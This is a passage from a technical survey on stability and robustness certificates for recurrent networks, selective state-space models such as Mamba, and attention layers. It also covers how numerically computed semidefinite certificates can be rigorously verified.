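Here $\beta_j$ is the average derivative of the output with respect to that shock. For normally distributed shocks, it also equals the average product of the output and the shock, so one can estimate it from data.

Now let the quantity to be predicted have a power-law memory,

$$m_t = \sum_{j\ge1} c\,j^{-p} Z_{t+1-j}, \qquad p > 1.$$

With $c = 1$ and $p = 1.1$, the shock at lag 100 still has weight 0.0063, while an influence of $0.9^{j-1}$ has fallen to 0.00003 at $j = 100$. Because the shocks are independent, the squared differences add across lags, and the network's mean squared error is at least $\sum_j (c\,j^{-p} - \beta_j)^2$.

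Let $J$ be the lag after which the exponential bound stays below half the power law. Each later term contributes at least a quarter of $c^2j^{-2p}$, so the error is at least

$$\frac{c^2}{4(2p-1)}\,J^{1-2p}.$$

In the example with $L_yL_u = 1$, $J$ is 48 for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 802 for $\alpha = 0.99$. The corresponding lower limits on the error are about 0.002 and 0.00007.

Solving for $\alpha$ gives Song's law. If the mean squared error is at most a small number $\tau$, then

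$$\log\frac1\alpha \le C\,\tau^{1/(2p-1)}\log\frac{e}{\tau}$$

for a constant $C$ that depends on $c$, $p$, $L_u$ and $L_y$. For $p = 1.1$, a tenfold reduction in error requires $\alpha$ to move almost seven times closer to 1, apart from the logarithmic factor. For $p = 2$, it has to move only about twice as close. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a network can have $\alpha$ near 1 and still put the wrong weights on old inputs.

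Larger weights can also compensate for some forgetting. At $\alpha = 0.9$, doubling $L_yL_u$ extends the bound by six or seven steps. If the weights can grow without limit as the network gets wider, the law no longer applies.

### Testing the law with matched controls

Song trained a linear network with separate decay rates for each state, and a gated network whose gates depend on the input. Both had a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.8 and limits on their weights that did not grow with size. The target summed 64 past shocks with power-law weights ($p = 1.1$). Two control targets had exponential weights, one decaying by a factor of 0.8 per step, as fast as the networks' limit, and the other by a factor of 0.9. The table shows the unexplained share of the target's variance at the largest size, 128 states.

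| Target | Linear network | Gated network |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 0.8 per step | 0.0007% | 0.2% |
| Power law | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Exponential, 0.9 per step | 4.5% | above the power-law value |

The slower of the two exponential controls was the hardest target, which suggests that difficulty depends on whether the target outlasts the contraction limit, rather than simply on whether it follows a power law. Widening the linear network from 2 to 128 states changed its error on this target by only about 1 per cent.

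With 16 states, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.995 cut the linear network's unexplained share of the power-law target from 6.2 per cent to 0.00075 per cent. The gated network stopped improving at about 0.2 per cent, which is consistent with the condition not being sufficient. At the highest values of $\alpha$, the networks' memory lasts longer than the 64-step target, so these runs don't test the law's prediction for unlimited memory. They also don't test recurrences like $\tanh(Wh)$, because the gated network was linear in its previous state.

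A small transformer reached 0.056 per cent on the power-law target. Attention can access all 64 inputs directly, so it does not have to overcome decay within that window.

### Earlier theorems on long memory

The phrase "curse of memory" comes from Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They studied stable linear networks in continuous time and proved that, with enough neurons, these can approximate any target in a broad class of linear input-output maps. The required number depends on how quickly the target forgets. If its response to a constant input settles at least as fast as $e^{-bt}$, a network of width $m$ achieves an error of at most a constant times

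$$\frac{1}{b\,m^q},$$

where $q$ measures the smoothness of the response. For targets with long memory, Li and colleagues found that the number of neurons grows exponentially and training slows down exponentially too. *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (2023) compares this with the curse of dimensionality, in which the cost of approximating a function grows exponentially with its number of inputs.

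For a power-law target, Song's count is much lower. The best achievable error of a linear network with $r$ states falls like $e^{-\text{constant}\cdot\sqrt r}$, so the number of states needed for an error of $\tau$ grows only like $\log^2(1/\tau)$. Going from an error of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ takes about four times as many states. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues consider the worst case over all bounded inputs, while Song considers the mean squared error for one smooth memory law. Song also lets the decay rates move as close to 1 as needed, so for power-law memory, network size is a smaller obstacle than a fixed limit on $\alpha$.

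Conversely, other theorems establish what properties a target must have if stable networks can approximate it. Song cites such results by Wang and colleagues for nonlinear recurrent networks. Song also cites a proof by Wang and Xue that stacked state-space models forget exponentially too, so adding layers doesn't remove the limit.

### Factors close to 1

For a task with a known maximum length, a contraction factor close enough to 1 is sufficient to retain information, but it makes the state more sensitive to input errors. The state of $h_{t+1} = 0.999\,h_t + u_t$ retains 37 per cent of its value after 1,000 steps, but the gain from a constant input to the state is 1,000. A constant input error of 0.001 can therefore eventually shift the state by 1, as much as a stored value of 1.

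The latch is far more robust. If its input never exceeds 0.2 in magnitude, a state that starts at 0.96 stays above 0.92 forever, because the nonlinearity keeps restoring it. So a memory required to contract everywhere can be more fragile than one that isn't contracting.

### Certificates for each stored value

The latch can have certificates that hold only in a region. For $|u_t| \le 0.2$, the interval $[0.8, 1]$ is invariant, since a state of 0.8 moves to at least 0.885. The update's slope there is at most 0.44, so any two runs in the interval with the same inputs converge quickly. By symmetry, the same is true of $[-1, -0.8]$. Together, the two certificates prove that the neuron keeps its bit, stored as the sign of its state, while the effects of the exact starting value and of old inputs die out.

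These certificates do not cover writing a new value to memory. An input of 2 takes the state out of its interval, and a separate argument has to show that the state reaches the other interval. A parity tracker needs such an argument for every 1 in the input. Runs with the same parity can still converge, but the proof has to follow the jumps between regions. Finding the regions becomes the hard part when there are many neurons and many stored values.

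### Contraction on average

A network can also hold its state on some inputs and forget it on others. Suppose a gate multiplies the state by 1 on most inputs and by 0.5 on a reset symbol. If one symbol in ten is a reset, the gap between two runs shrinks by a factor of $0.5^{0.1}$, or about 0.93, per step on average. But a sequence without resets preserves the gap, so the smallest factor that holds for every input is 1.

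This is how selective models can retain information for long periods. Song notes that his law does not cover networks that contract only on average. If the waiting times between resets follow a power law, the average influence of an old input decays no faster than a power law. But the guarantee now depends on which inputs occur, so it may be adequate for sensor data with known statistics but gives no protection against an adversary who can leave out the resets. Miller and Hardt's measurements on real text have the same limitation.

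### Shrinking areas instead of distances

A generalisation called $k$-contraction, where $k$ is a dimension rather than a window length, permits several resting states. Ordinary contraction shrinks every distance, while 2-contraction only has to shrink every area, so the distance between two states may grow in one direction if it shrinks fast enough in the others. A system is $k$-contracting in the Euclidean norm if the $k$ largest eigenvalues of $(J + J^\top)/2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian, add up to less than a fixed negative number. For $k = 1$, this is the matrix measure test for contraction.

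In continuous time and with constant input, every bounded run of a 2-contracting network converges to a resting state, though different runs may reach different ones. Such a network has no cycles because, among all surfaces with a given cycle as their edge, one would have the smallest area. The network's dynamics would move this surface to one with the same edge but a smaller area, which is a contradiction.

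The standard test in other norms uses a matrix with one row for each choice of $k$ neurons, or 2,016 rows for 64 neurons and $k = 2$. Dalin, Ofir and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying k-Contraction without Computing k-Compounds*, replace it with a condition on the original Jacobian,

$$\mathrm{tr}(J) + (n-k)\,\mu(-J) \le -\eta < 0,$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(J)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries and $\mu$ is the matrix measure. They apply it to the three-neuron Hopfield network

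$$\dot x_i = -\frac{x_i}{r} + \sum_{j=1}^{3} \tanh(x_j), \qquad r = 0.49.$$

The network has resting states at zero and near $\pm(1.24,\,1.24,\,1.24)$, so it is not contracting in any norm. Near zero, gaps between trajectories grow at rate 0.96 along the diagonal but shrink at rate 2.04 perpendicular to the diagonal, so areas shrink. The test of Dalin and colleagues succeeds for every $r < 1/2$. Summing the two largest eigenvalues directly gives the exact limit, $r < 2/3$, so the simpler test is somewhat conservative.

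In *k-Contraction in a Generalized Lurie System*, Ofir, Slotine and Margaliot (2023) derive a condition for k-contraction in feedback loops whose two parts are both nonlinear, using a measure of distance that can vary with the state. They also note that connecting two 2-contracting systems in series need not give a 2-contracting system. Unlike contraction, 2-contraction can therefore fail for a stack of layers even if each layer has it.

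The convergence result doesn't carry over to discrete time unchanged. A single neuron has no areas to shrink, so $h_{t+1} = -\tanh(2h_t)$ trivially satisfies the definition of 2-contraction, yet it alternates between 0.96 and −0.96 forever. The result also requires constant input, which is a serious restriction for a sequence model. In the Hopfield network, a brief change in input can move the state from one resting point to the other, and 2-contraction guarantees no minimum size for that change.

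## State-space models with input-dependent dynamics, and attention

A selective state-space model computes its decay factors from the input. The best-known example is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023 as a faster alternative to the transformer. Transformers use attention instead of recurrence, so certifying them raises different problems.

### The selective scan

Mamba's recurrent part, the selective scan, consists of many independent scalar recurrences, or cells. Each cell has a fixed decay rate $\lambda > 0$. At every step the model computes a step size $\Delta_t > 0$, an input weight $B_t$ and an output weight $C_t$ from the input, and the cell updates its state by

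$$h_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}\,h_{t-1} + \big(1-e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}\big)\frac{B_t u_t}{\lambda}.$$

A large step size replaces most of the old state, and a step size near zero leaves it almost unchanged.

If the coefficients were fixed, the update would be $h_t = a h_{t-1} + b u_t$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1. The difference between two runs would satisfy the same equation, and the gain from input to state would be $|b|/(1-a)$. *Generalization Error Analysis for Selective State-Space Models Through the Lens of Attention* (2025) notes that stability is easy to impose on models with fixed coefficients, and L2RU relies on this.

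A recurrence with varying coefficients can be unstable even if every matrix it uses is stable (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*). For example, alternating between the two stable matrices from the earlier section on parameterization, each with a single off-diagonal entry of 4, can multiply the state by 16 every two steps.

Mamba does not have this problem because all its decay factors come from the same fixed matrix. Without input, a step of size $\Delta_1$ followed by one of size $\Delta_2$ has the same effect as a single step of size $\Delta_1+\Delta_2$. Cao and colleagues therefore treat the scan as irregular samples of one stable continuous-time system and prove that bounded inputs produce bounded outputs.

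The scan is still not contracting in the sense used so far. Mamba computes a number $z_t$ from the input and sets $\Delta_t = \log(1+e^{z_t})$, the softplus of $z_t$. Since $\Delta_t$ can be arbitrarily close to zero, the decay factor can be arbitrarily close to 1, and no $\alpha$ below 1 bounds it for every input. Changing the input also changes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, so two runs with different inputs no longer follow the same recurrence.

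### A bound that holds at every length

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, bound the effect of such a change on one cell. Write $a_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}$ and $c_t = B_tu_t/\lambda$. The update becomes

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + (1-a_t)\,c_t,$$

a weighted average of the old state and the value $c_t$ towards which the input pulls it. If $|c_t| \le M$ at every step, the interval $[-M, M]$ is invariant.

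Let a tilde mark the second run, and let $e_t = h_t - \tilde h_t$. Subtracting the two updates gives

$$e_t = a_t e_{t-1} + (1-a_t)(c_t-\tilde c_t) + (a_t-\tilde a_t)(\tilde h_{t-1}-\tilde c_t).$$

The last term comes from the change in the decay factor. If it added a fixed amount at every step, the errors could pile up whenever $a_t$ is close to 1. To rule this out, Humphries and Midgley require the step sizes of the two runs to differ by at most a factor $e^\rho$:

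$$|\log\Delta_t - \log\tilde\Delta_t| \le \rho.$$

The function $1-e^{-x}$ is concave and zero at zero, so multiplying $x$ by $e^\rho$ multiplies the function by at most $e^\rho$. It follows that

$$|a_t - \tilde a_t| \le (e^\rho-1)(1-a_t).$$

The change in the decay factor is now proportional to $1-a_t$, the weight of the new input. Since $\tilde h_{t-1}$ and $\tilde c_t$ both lie in $[-M,M]$, they differ by at most $2M$. With $\eta$ as a bound on $|c_t-\tilde c_t|$,

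$$|e_t| \le a_t|e_{t-1}| + (1-a_t)\,E, \qquad E = \eta + 2M(e^\rho-1).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old gap and $E$. Two runs that start from the same state in $[-M,M]$ therefore stay within $E$ of each other at every step, however slowly the cell's memory decays. For $M = 1$, $\eta = 0$ and step sizes that differ by at most 1 per cent, the bound is 0.02.

Softplus suits this condition because the slope of $\log\Delta$ with respect to $z$ is always below 1. A change of at most $\zeta$ in $z_t$ therefore gives $\rho \le \zeta$, even where the step size is almost zero.

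To see how tight the bound is, let $c_t$ alternate between $M$ and $-M$ in both runs. The first run takes steps $e^\rho$ times as large as the second when $c_t = M$, and the second run takes the larger steps when $c_t = -M$. If all the steps are small, the first run settles near $M\tanh(\rho/2)$ and the second near $-M\tanh(\rho/2)$. Adding $\eta$ to $c_t$ in the first run brings the gap close to

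$$\eta + 2M\tanh(\rho/2).$$

The bound is therefore at most $e^\rho+1$ times the best possible one, a factor of about 2 for small changes. It is looser for larger changes, and above $\rho = \log 2$ it is worse than the trivial bound $2M+\eta$. Humphries and Midgley also used gradient ascent to search for pairs of runs with a gap larger than the value above, with sequences of up to 1,000 steps, and found none.

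Mamba's released code uses the simpler input term $\Delta_tB_tu_t$, which can pull the state further than $c_t$ when the step size is large. The bound for this version needs an upper limit on the step size but still no lower limit. Neither bound covers Mamba-3, whose decay factors are complex numbers.

### Why an additive condition needs a minimum step size

Cao and colleagues measure the change in step size by $|\Delta_t-\tilde\Delta_t|$. Their bound grows linearly with sequence length unless the step size has a positive lower limit. With such a limit, the bound levels off at a value that is inversely proportional to the limit when the limit is small.

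Some growth is unavoidable under an additive condition. Suppose both runs start at $M$ and the input pulls both towards $-M$. The first run has a step size of almost zero and stays where it is, while the second has a step size of 0.01 and moves steadily towards $-M$. The gap eventually approaches $2M$, even though the step sizes differ by only about 0.01. The log condition excludes this pair because the ratio of the step sizes is huge.

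Humphries and Midgley compared the two approaches on models trained on one day of order-book data (outstanding buy and sell orders) for a US stock-market fund. The models read 43 features over 100 updates and predict the price change over the next 100. Each has two Mamba blocks of 2,048 cells. One model keeps its step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other uses softplus. The table shows each bound on how far a block's output can move per unit change in its normalised input. The additive bound is a slightly tighter version of Cao and colleagues' bound.

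| Step size and block | Log condition, every length | Additive, no floor, 5,000 steps | Additive, with floor, long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited range, first | $9.3\cdot10^6$ | $5.0\cdot10^9$ | $2.2\cdot10^8$ |
| Limited range, second | $6.1\cdot10^6$ | $3.3\cdot10^9$ | $1.4\cdot10^8$ |
| Softplus, first | $1.9\cdot10^7$ | $3.6\cdot10^{11}$ | $3.9\cdot10^{26}$ |
| Softplus, second | $1.5\cdot10^7$ | $2.9\cdot10^{11}$ | $4.1\cdot10^{22}$ |

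With the limited range, the additive bound is tighter for at most the first eight steps. With softplus, it is looser at every length because the smallest floor that the weights guarantee is about $10^{-21}$.

Even the better bounds, which use the log condition, are very loose. Gradient attacks on four held-out windows found changes 300,000 to 3.2 million times smaller than these bounds allow. Some of this gap may be due to weak attacks, but most of it arises because the bounds cover every possible input. When Humphries and Midgley computed a bound around one known input sequence, it was at most 12.7 times the largest change found. Using the log condition made almost no difference to this local bound.

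The block bound is loose even though the result for a single cell is near-optimal, because it assumes that every cell, gate and output weight reaches its worst case together, which probably no input can achieve. Humphries and Midgley compared the bound after each stage with the effect of random perturbations, and found that the gate and output projection added the largest factor of looseness, about 100 to 150. Their certificates also cover one block at a time, and composing them through a whole model would multiply the looseness.

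### What a Lyapunov exponent proves

*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) studies the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average rate at which a tiny gap between two states grows. For a Mamba cell, the exponent is the average of $\log a_t$. Since $a_t$ is below 1, the exponent is never positive, so gaps do not grow exponentially.

This calculation holds $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ at their original values. It covers a brief disturbance within one layer, after which both runs receive the same input and use the same coefficients again. It does not cover an input that differs at every step. An exponent of zero also allows a gap that never shrinks, or errors that add up linearly.

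Halloran and colleagues apply their result to mixed precision, where a computer rounds many intermediate values to 16 bits, which introduces differences at every step. They tested two 16-bit formats on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Switching a pretrained Mamba model to these formats changed its accuracy by an average of 0.10 and 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.13 and 0.41 points for Pythia transformers. Mamba's recurrence therefore caused no unusual sensitivity on these questions, but the tests did not search for worst-case inputs.

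### Separating selection from input

Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, treat the input's two roles as separate signals. A selection signal $x$ sets the coefficients, and a driving input $u$ enters the recurrence:

$$\dot h = A(\Delta,x)\,h + B(\Delta,x)\,u, \qquad y = C(\Delta,x)\,h.$$

A system is passive if its stored energy $V$ never grows by more than the energy supplied from outside, measured by the integral of $u^\top y$. It is strictly dissipative if it also loses energy at a rate of at least $\beta|h|^2$. If $V$ lies between $k_1|h|^2$ and $k_2|h|^2$, then without a driving input

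$$\dot V \le -\beta|h|^2 \le -\frac{\beta}{k_2}V,$$

so the state decays exponentially for every selection signal. With a driving input, Zubić and Scaramuzza prove input-to-state stability (ISS), uniformly over all selection signals, if one quadratic $V$ satisfies a linear matrix inequality (LMI) at every selection value.

In a real model, $x$ and $u$ are the same signal, which this theorem includes as a special case. The theorem bounds the state of a single run, but it does not give incremental ISS (δISS), because two runs with different inputs also have different selection signals.

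The hypothesis of strict dissipativity is also demanding. Consider one cell $\dot h = -\lambda\Delta h + \Delta B u$ with output $y = Ch$ and stored energy $V = \tfrac12 qh^2$. Strict dissipativity requires

$$-q\lambda\Delta h^2 + q\Delta B\,hu \le C\,hu - \beta h^2$$

for all $h$ and $u$. This is possible only if $C = q\Delta B$ and $q\lambda\Delta \ge \beta$. The output weight would have to match the input weight at every selection value, and the step size would need a floor. Mamba computes $B$ and $C$ separately, and softplus provides no floor. Zubić and Scaramuzza do not claim that trained Mamba models satisfy a common quadratic condition of this kind.

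They use a discrete-time version of the LMI as a training penalty instead. At sampled inputs, they compute the largest positive eigenvalue of a matrix that should have no positive eigenvalues, and add it to the loss. They tested the penalty in a forecasting model with a Mamba component, on seven data sets and four forecast lengths. In all 28 combinations it reduced the average violation by roughly 92 per cent, while the forecasting error rose by less than 0.018 per cent. When they corrupted the inputs with noise, spikes or missing blocks, the penalty improved the internal stability measures but did not make the forecasts more robust.

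Penalising violations at sampled inputs does not prove that the LMI holds for all inputs. The remaining violations break the condition, and even if there were none at the samples, the LMI could fail between them. In a general recurrence, the state might shrink by 10 per cent at every sampled input but grow by 40 per cent in a narrow range between two samples. An input that stayed in that range would make the state grow without limit. Ruling this out would require a bound on how quickly the matrix changes with the input, along with a fine enough grid. With 64 input dimensions, a grid with only ten values per dimension has $10^{64}$ points. Zubić and Scaramuzza state that their condition does not certify the full network, which also contains normalisation, skip connections and routing.

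The same difficulty affects controllers that use Mamba to predict the plant's behavior. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) outlines how to bound each component's Lipschitz constant but leaves a full stability analysis to future work.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

For each element of a sequence, or token, dot-product attention computes a score for every token it can attend to. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Changing a token can therefore change both the values and the weights.

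Three one-dimensional tokens $(x, R, -R)$ are enough to show the problem. Let the score be the product of two tokens and let each value be the token itself. At $x = 0$ all weights are equal and the first output is zero. Its derivative with respect to $x$ is

$$\frac{2R^2+1}{3},$$

which is 67 for $R = 10$ and 6,667 for $R = 100$. No constant works for every $R$.

For bounded tokens, a finite constant exists. In their survey, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list several, including one by Castin and colleagues for $n$ tokens of length at most $R$:

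$$\sqrt3\,\|W_V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n}.$$

Here $W_V$ produces the values and $A$ combines the weight matrices that produce the attention scores. If both norms are 1 and $R = 1$, the bound is 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. Raising $R$ to 10 increases the bound for 100 tokens to about 3,500.

The growth with $n$ comes from adding up changes over the whole sequence. If every token attends to the same one, a change in that token moves all $n$ outputs, and the Euclidean norm of the total change grows like $\sqrt n$. This growth disappears if we measure the largest change in any single token. Suppose every token moves by at most a small $\delta$. Each score then changes by at most about $2\|A\|R\delta$, and because the weights always sum to 1, each output changes by at most

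$$\|W_V\|\,(1+2\|A\|R^2)\,\delta$$

for any number of tokens. The dependence on $R$ remains.

### What normalisation and modified attention restore

Layer normalisation bounds $R$. It subtracts the average of a token's entries and divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, where $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, so a normalised token with $d$ entries has length at most $\sqrt d$ before any learned scaling. With $d = 64$ and both norms equal to 1, the last formula gives a factor of 129 at every context length.

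However, normalisation can amplify small changes in a token whose entries are almost equal, by a factor of 316 with the common setting $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. The bound on amplification is then about 41,000 for one attention layer with a skip connection, and about $10^{55}$ for twelve such layers. Amplification is much smaller at typical inputs. In the order-book model with a limited step size, Humphries and Midgley found an amplification of at most 3.9 at inputs that occur in the data, but about 653 at a constant input.

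Other designs change attention itself. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract the attention average from the token that asks the query:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\sum_j p_j\,Ay_j, \qquad p_j \propto e^{x^\top Ay_j},$$

where the $y_j$ are the context tokens and $\eta$ is now a step size. This is one step of gradient descent on a convex function of $x$. The derivative of the update is $I-\eta H$, where $H$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay_j$ under the attention weights. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and the largest $|Ay_j|^2$. If $\eta$ is at most 2 divided by that number, the update never enlarges a difference between two queries, for any context length.

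The guarantee assumes bounded tokens, a shared matrix for scores and values, and a fixed context. For changes in the context, Furuya and colleagues prove only that a finite constant exists, again independent of the number of tokens. They also prove that such networks can approximate every scalar function with matching Lipschitz limits, but not that training finds a good approximation.

### A growing context is not a state

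A length-independent bound for an attention layer is not a recurrent certificate. The certificates in earlier sections apply one inequality repeatedly to a state of fixed size. A transformer that generates text stores keys and values for all earlier tokens, and this store grows with every step, so no matrix $P$ of fixed size can measure the gap between two runs. Stored entries also don't decay, so a difference in the first token's entry remains after 10,000 steps, and attention can give that entry almost all the weight at any time. If the model feeds its own outputs back as inputs, the bound for one pass also multiplies from step to step.

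Limiting the context to the last $L$ tokens gives a memory of fixed size. Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026), in *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, use such a window for a controller. Their transformer reads the recent history of a robot's measured states and targets and sets the cost function of a predictive controller, which then chooses the robot's actions. Because a transformer has no real recurrent state, they analyse a "virtual" one:

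$$z_{k+1} = r_2\,g_k + f(g_k), \qquad g_k = \mathrm{norm}\big(r_1 z_k + \mathrm{attention}(z_k, p_k)\big).$$

Here $p_k$ is the window of observations, $f$ is a feedforward network with weight matrices $W_i$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are skip weights between 0 and 1. The entries of each observation vector must lie between $-1/D$ and $1/D$, where $D$ is its dimension. In the maximum norm, the virtual system is δISS if

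$$\Big(r_2+\prod_i\|W_i\|\Big)\,\frac{2(1-1/D)\,s}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}^2+\epsilon}}\,(r_1+\ell) < 1.$$

Here $s$ is the largest learned scale in the normalisation, $\sigma_{\min}$ is a lower bound on $\sigma$, and $\ell$ bounds the sensitivity of attention to $z_k$.

For $D = 64$, $s = 1$ and $\sigma_{\min} = 0$, the middle factor is 623 with $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 6.2 with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Marino and colleagues use an $\epsilon$ of about 0.1 in their training penalty. The guarantee applies to the network only if its own normalisation uses an $\epsilon$ at least as large. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a first factor of 1 and $r_1 = 0.1$, $\ell$ must be below 0.061.

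The formula for $\ell$ contains $L/2$, so a longer window requires smaller learned weights in the attention layer. This factor seems avoidable. If each score changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the absolute changes in the softmax outputs sum to at most $\varepsilon$, whatever $L$ is. Replacing $L/2$ by 1 would relax the limit on the learned weights tenfold for a window of 20 steps.

The controller changes the robot's motion, which changes the next observations, so δISS of the transformer alone is not enough. Marino and colleagues show that, with the transformer's output fixed, the predictive controller makes the robot's trajectories contract up to a small remaining error. A small-gain condition limits how strongly the transformer and the controlled robot may affect each other. They enforce this condition during training and test the controller on quadrotor flight and on groups of robots under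 heavy noise and disturbances.

The analysis assumes bounded states, smooth dynamics, a long enough planning horizon and a cost function that is strongly convex along the planned path. It also assumes the robot stays away from its constraints, so the contraction result does not cover a quadrotor that reaches its thrust limit or comes close to an obstacle.

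## Whether a numerically computed certificate is a proof

The theorems behind these certificates require that $P$ and the multipliers satisfy a matrix inequality exactly, and that the network computes with real numbers. In practice, a certificate can be false because the semidefinite programming (SDP) solver returns matrices that satisfy the inequality only approximately, because the program that checks them makes rounding errors, or because the deployed network rounds its numbers at every step.

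### What the solver returns

Most SDP solvers improve a candidate solution step by step and stop when the remaining constraint violation is small enough. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, put the typical violation at about $10^{-8}$. They warn against trusting the figure the solver reports, because the solver computes it in floating-point arithmetic.

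Whether a violation of $10^{-8}$ matters depends on the scale of $P$. Take the neuron $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5\,h_t + u_t)$, in which the gap between two runs can grow by half at every step. With the signs reversed, the contraction condition for $\alpha = 0.9$ is

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.81P & -1.5Q \\ -1.5Q & 2Q-P \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

No positive $P$ and $Q$ satisfy the matrix inequality. But for $P = Q = 10^{-9}$ the smallest eigenvalue is about $-6\cdot10^{-10}$, so a solver that tolerates violations of $10^{-8}$ reports success. Requiring $P \succeq I$ prevents this, because the smallest eigenvalue then stays below $-0.44$ for every $Q$, which is far outside the tolerance. Fixing only the trace of $P$ would not be enough, because in a larger network the weight on the unstable neuron could still be tiny while the other weights make up the trace.

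In the boiler example of Hilgert and Schwung, described earlier, the solver accepted an inequality that has no exact solution. Slides by Roux (2022) describe a program that starts with $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1.5^2$ and repeatedly replaces $x_1$ by $x_1x_2$ and then $x_2$ by $-x_1$. An optimiser returned a polynomial that was supposed to stay positive forever, but if the program starts at $(1.06,\,1.06)$, the polynomial is about $-2.4$ after three passes through the loop.

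### A rigorous check

The solver's output is only a proposed certificate, which a separate program can check without assuming the solver is correct. For the contraction condition, the check has three steps.

1. Read $P$, $Q$ and $\alpha$ as exact fractions. Every finite floating-point number already is one. Copy one triangle of $P$ onto the other to make it exactly symmetric, and set the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ to zero.
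2. Load the weights from the file that will be deployed and use them to rebuild the matrix
$$M = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha^2 P & -W^\top Q \\ -QW & 2Q-P \end{bmatrix}.$$
3. Prove that $M$ is positive definite. This also proves that $P$ and $Q$ are positive definite, because the diagonal blocks of $M$ must be.

The most direct proof is an exact factorisation, which eliminates one variable after another, as in solving linear equations. $M$ is positive definite exactly when every pivot is positive. The earlier gain certificate for the network with weight rows $(0.5,\,2)$ and $(0,\,0.5)$ passes this test. With $P = Q = \mathrm{diag}(2,\,35.9)$ and $\gamma = 8.5$, the pivots of its matrix are 1, 34.9, 72.25, 72.25 and approximately 0.486 and 0.124. The weights are exact binary fractions, so a computer stores them without rounding.

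Exact arithmetic becomes slow for large matrices because the fractions grow, and for a 64-neuron network they can reach thousands of digits. Rounding the solver's numbers to shorter fractions first makes the check faster. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2019) rounded a program invariant this way in *Synthesizing Basic Semialgebraic Invariants by Semidefinite Programming*. Their semidefinite programming solver returned the coefficient −1.9999999999993848. They changed it to −2, shortened the constant term, and proved the rounded invariant with Z3.

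A faster alternative is a floating-point Cholesky factorisation, which tries to write $M$ as $R^\top R$ with a triangular matrix $R$ and stops if it has to take the square root of a negative number. Because of rounding, it can run to completion even when $M$ has a slightly negative eigenvalue. Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, bounds the total effect of these errors by a number $c$. One subtracts $c$ from every diagonal entry, rounding down, and factorises the result. If the factorisation succeeds, $M$ is certainly positive definite. For a matrix with $s$ rows,

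$$c \approx (s+1)\,2^{-53}\,\mathrm{tr}(M)$$

in double precision, apart from a negligible term for numbers close to zero. A 64-neuron network gives $s = 128$, so with diagonal entries around 1, $c$ is about $2\cdot10^{-12}$. If the entries of $M$ are themselves rounded, one also subtracts a bound on the norm of that error.

Rump also gives a converse test. If the factorisation fails even after one adds a suitable small number to the diagonal, $M$ has a negative eigenvalue and the proposed certificate is wrong. The two tests leave a matrix undecided only if its smallest eigenvalue is extremely close to zero.

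Martin-Dorel and Roux implemented the first test in the proof assistant Coq, which checks every step of a proof mechanically. They prove that polynomials are non-negative by writing them as sums of squares, which requires a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries also satisfy certain equations. The solver's matrix violates these equations slightly, so Martin-Dorel and Roux measure the largest error $\delta$ and test the matrix after subtracting $s\delta$ from its diagonal, where $s$ is the number of rows. If the test succeeds, an exact solution exists nearby. With 1,000 rows and $\delta = 10^{-8}$, this subtraction is $10^{-5}$, far larger than the test's allowance for rounding, which is at most about $10^{-10}$. The contraction condition has no such equations, so one can test $M$ directly. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers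 for polynomial invariants*, address the same problem for program invariants.

### Why the certificate needs a margin

The first certificate derived for the neuron $h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.8\,h_t + u_t)$, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 2$, is correct for the exact weight 0.8 but false for a network deployed in single precision, where the nearest number to 0.8 is 0.800000012. Near zero, tanh is almost the identity, so the deployed neuron's best contraction factor is 0.800000012, and no choice of $P$ and $Q$ can prove 0.8. With $P = Q = 1$, the determinant of $M$ is zero for the weight 0.8 and about $-2\cdot10^{-8}$ for the stored weight. With the weaker requirement $\alpha = 0.81$, the determinant is 0.016 and the check succeeds easily.

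A matrix that only just satisfies a semidefinite inequality has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Rump calls verification in this case ill-posed because an arbitrarily small change in the data can change the answer, so his test proves positive definiteness, not semidefiniteness. All matrices sufficiently close to a strict solution of an inequality are also solutions, so one can round $P$ and $Q$ slightly without losing the proof.

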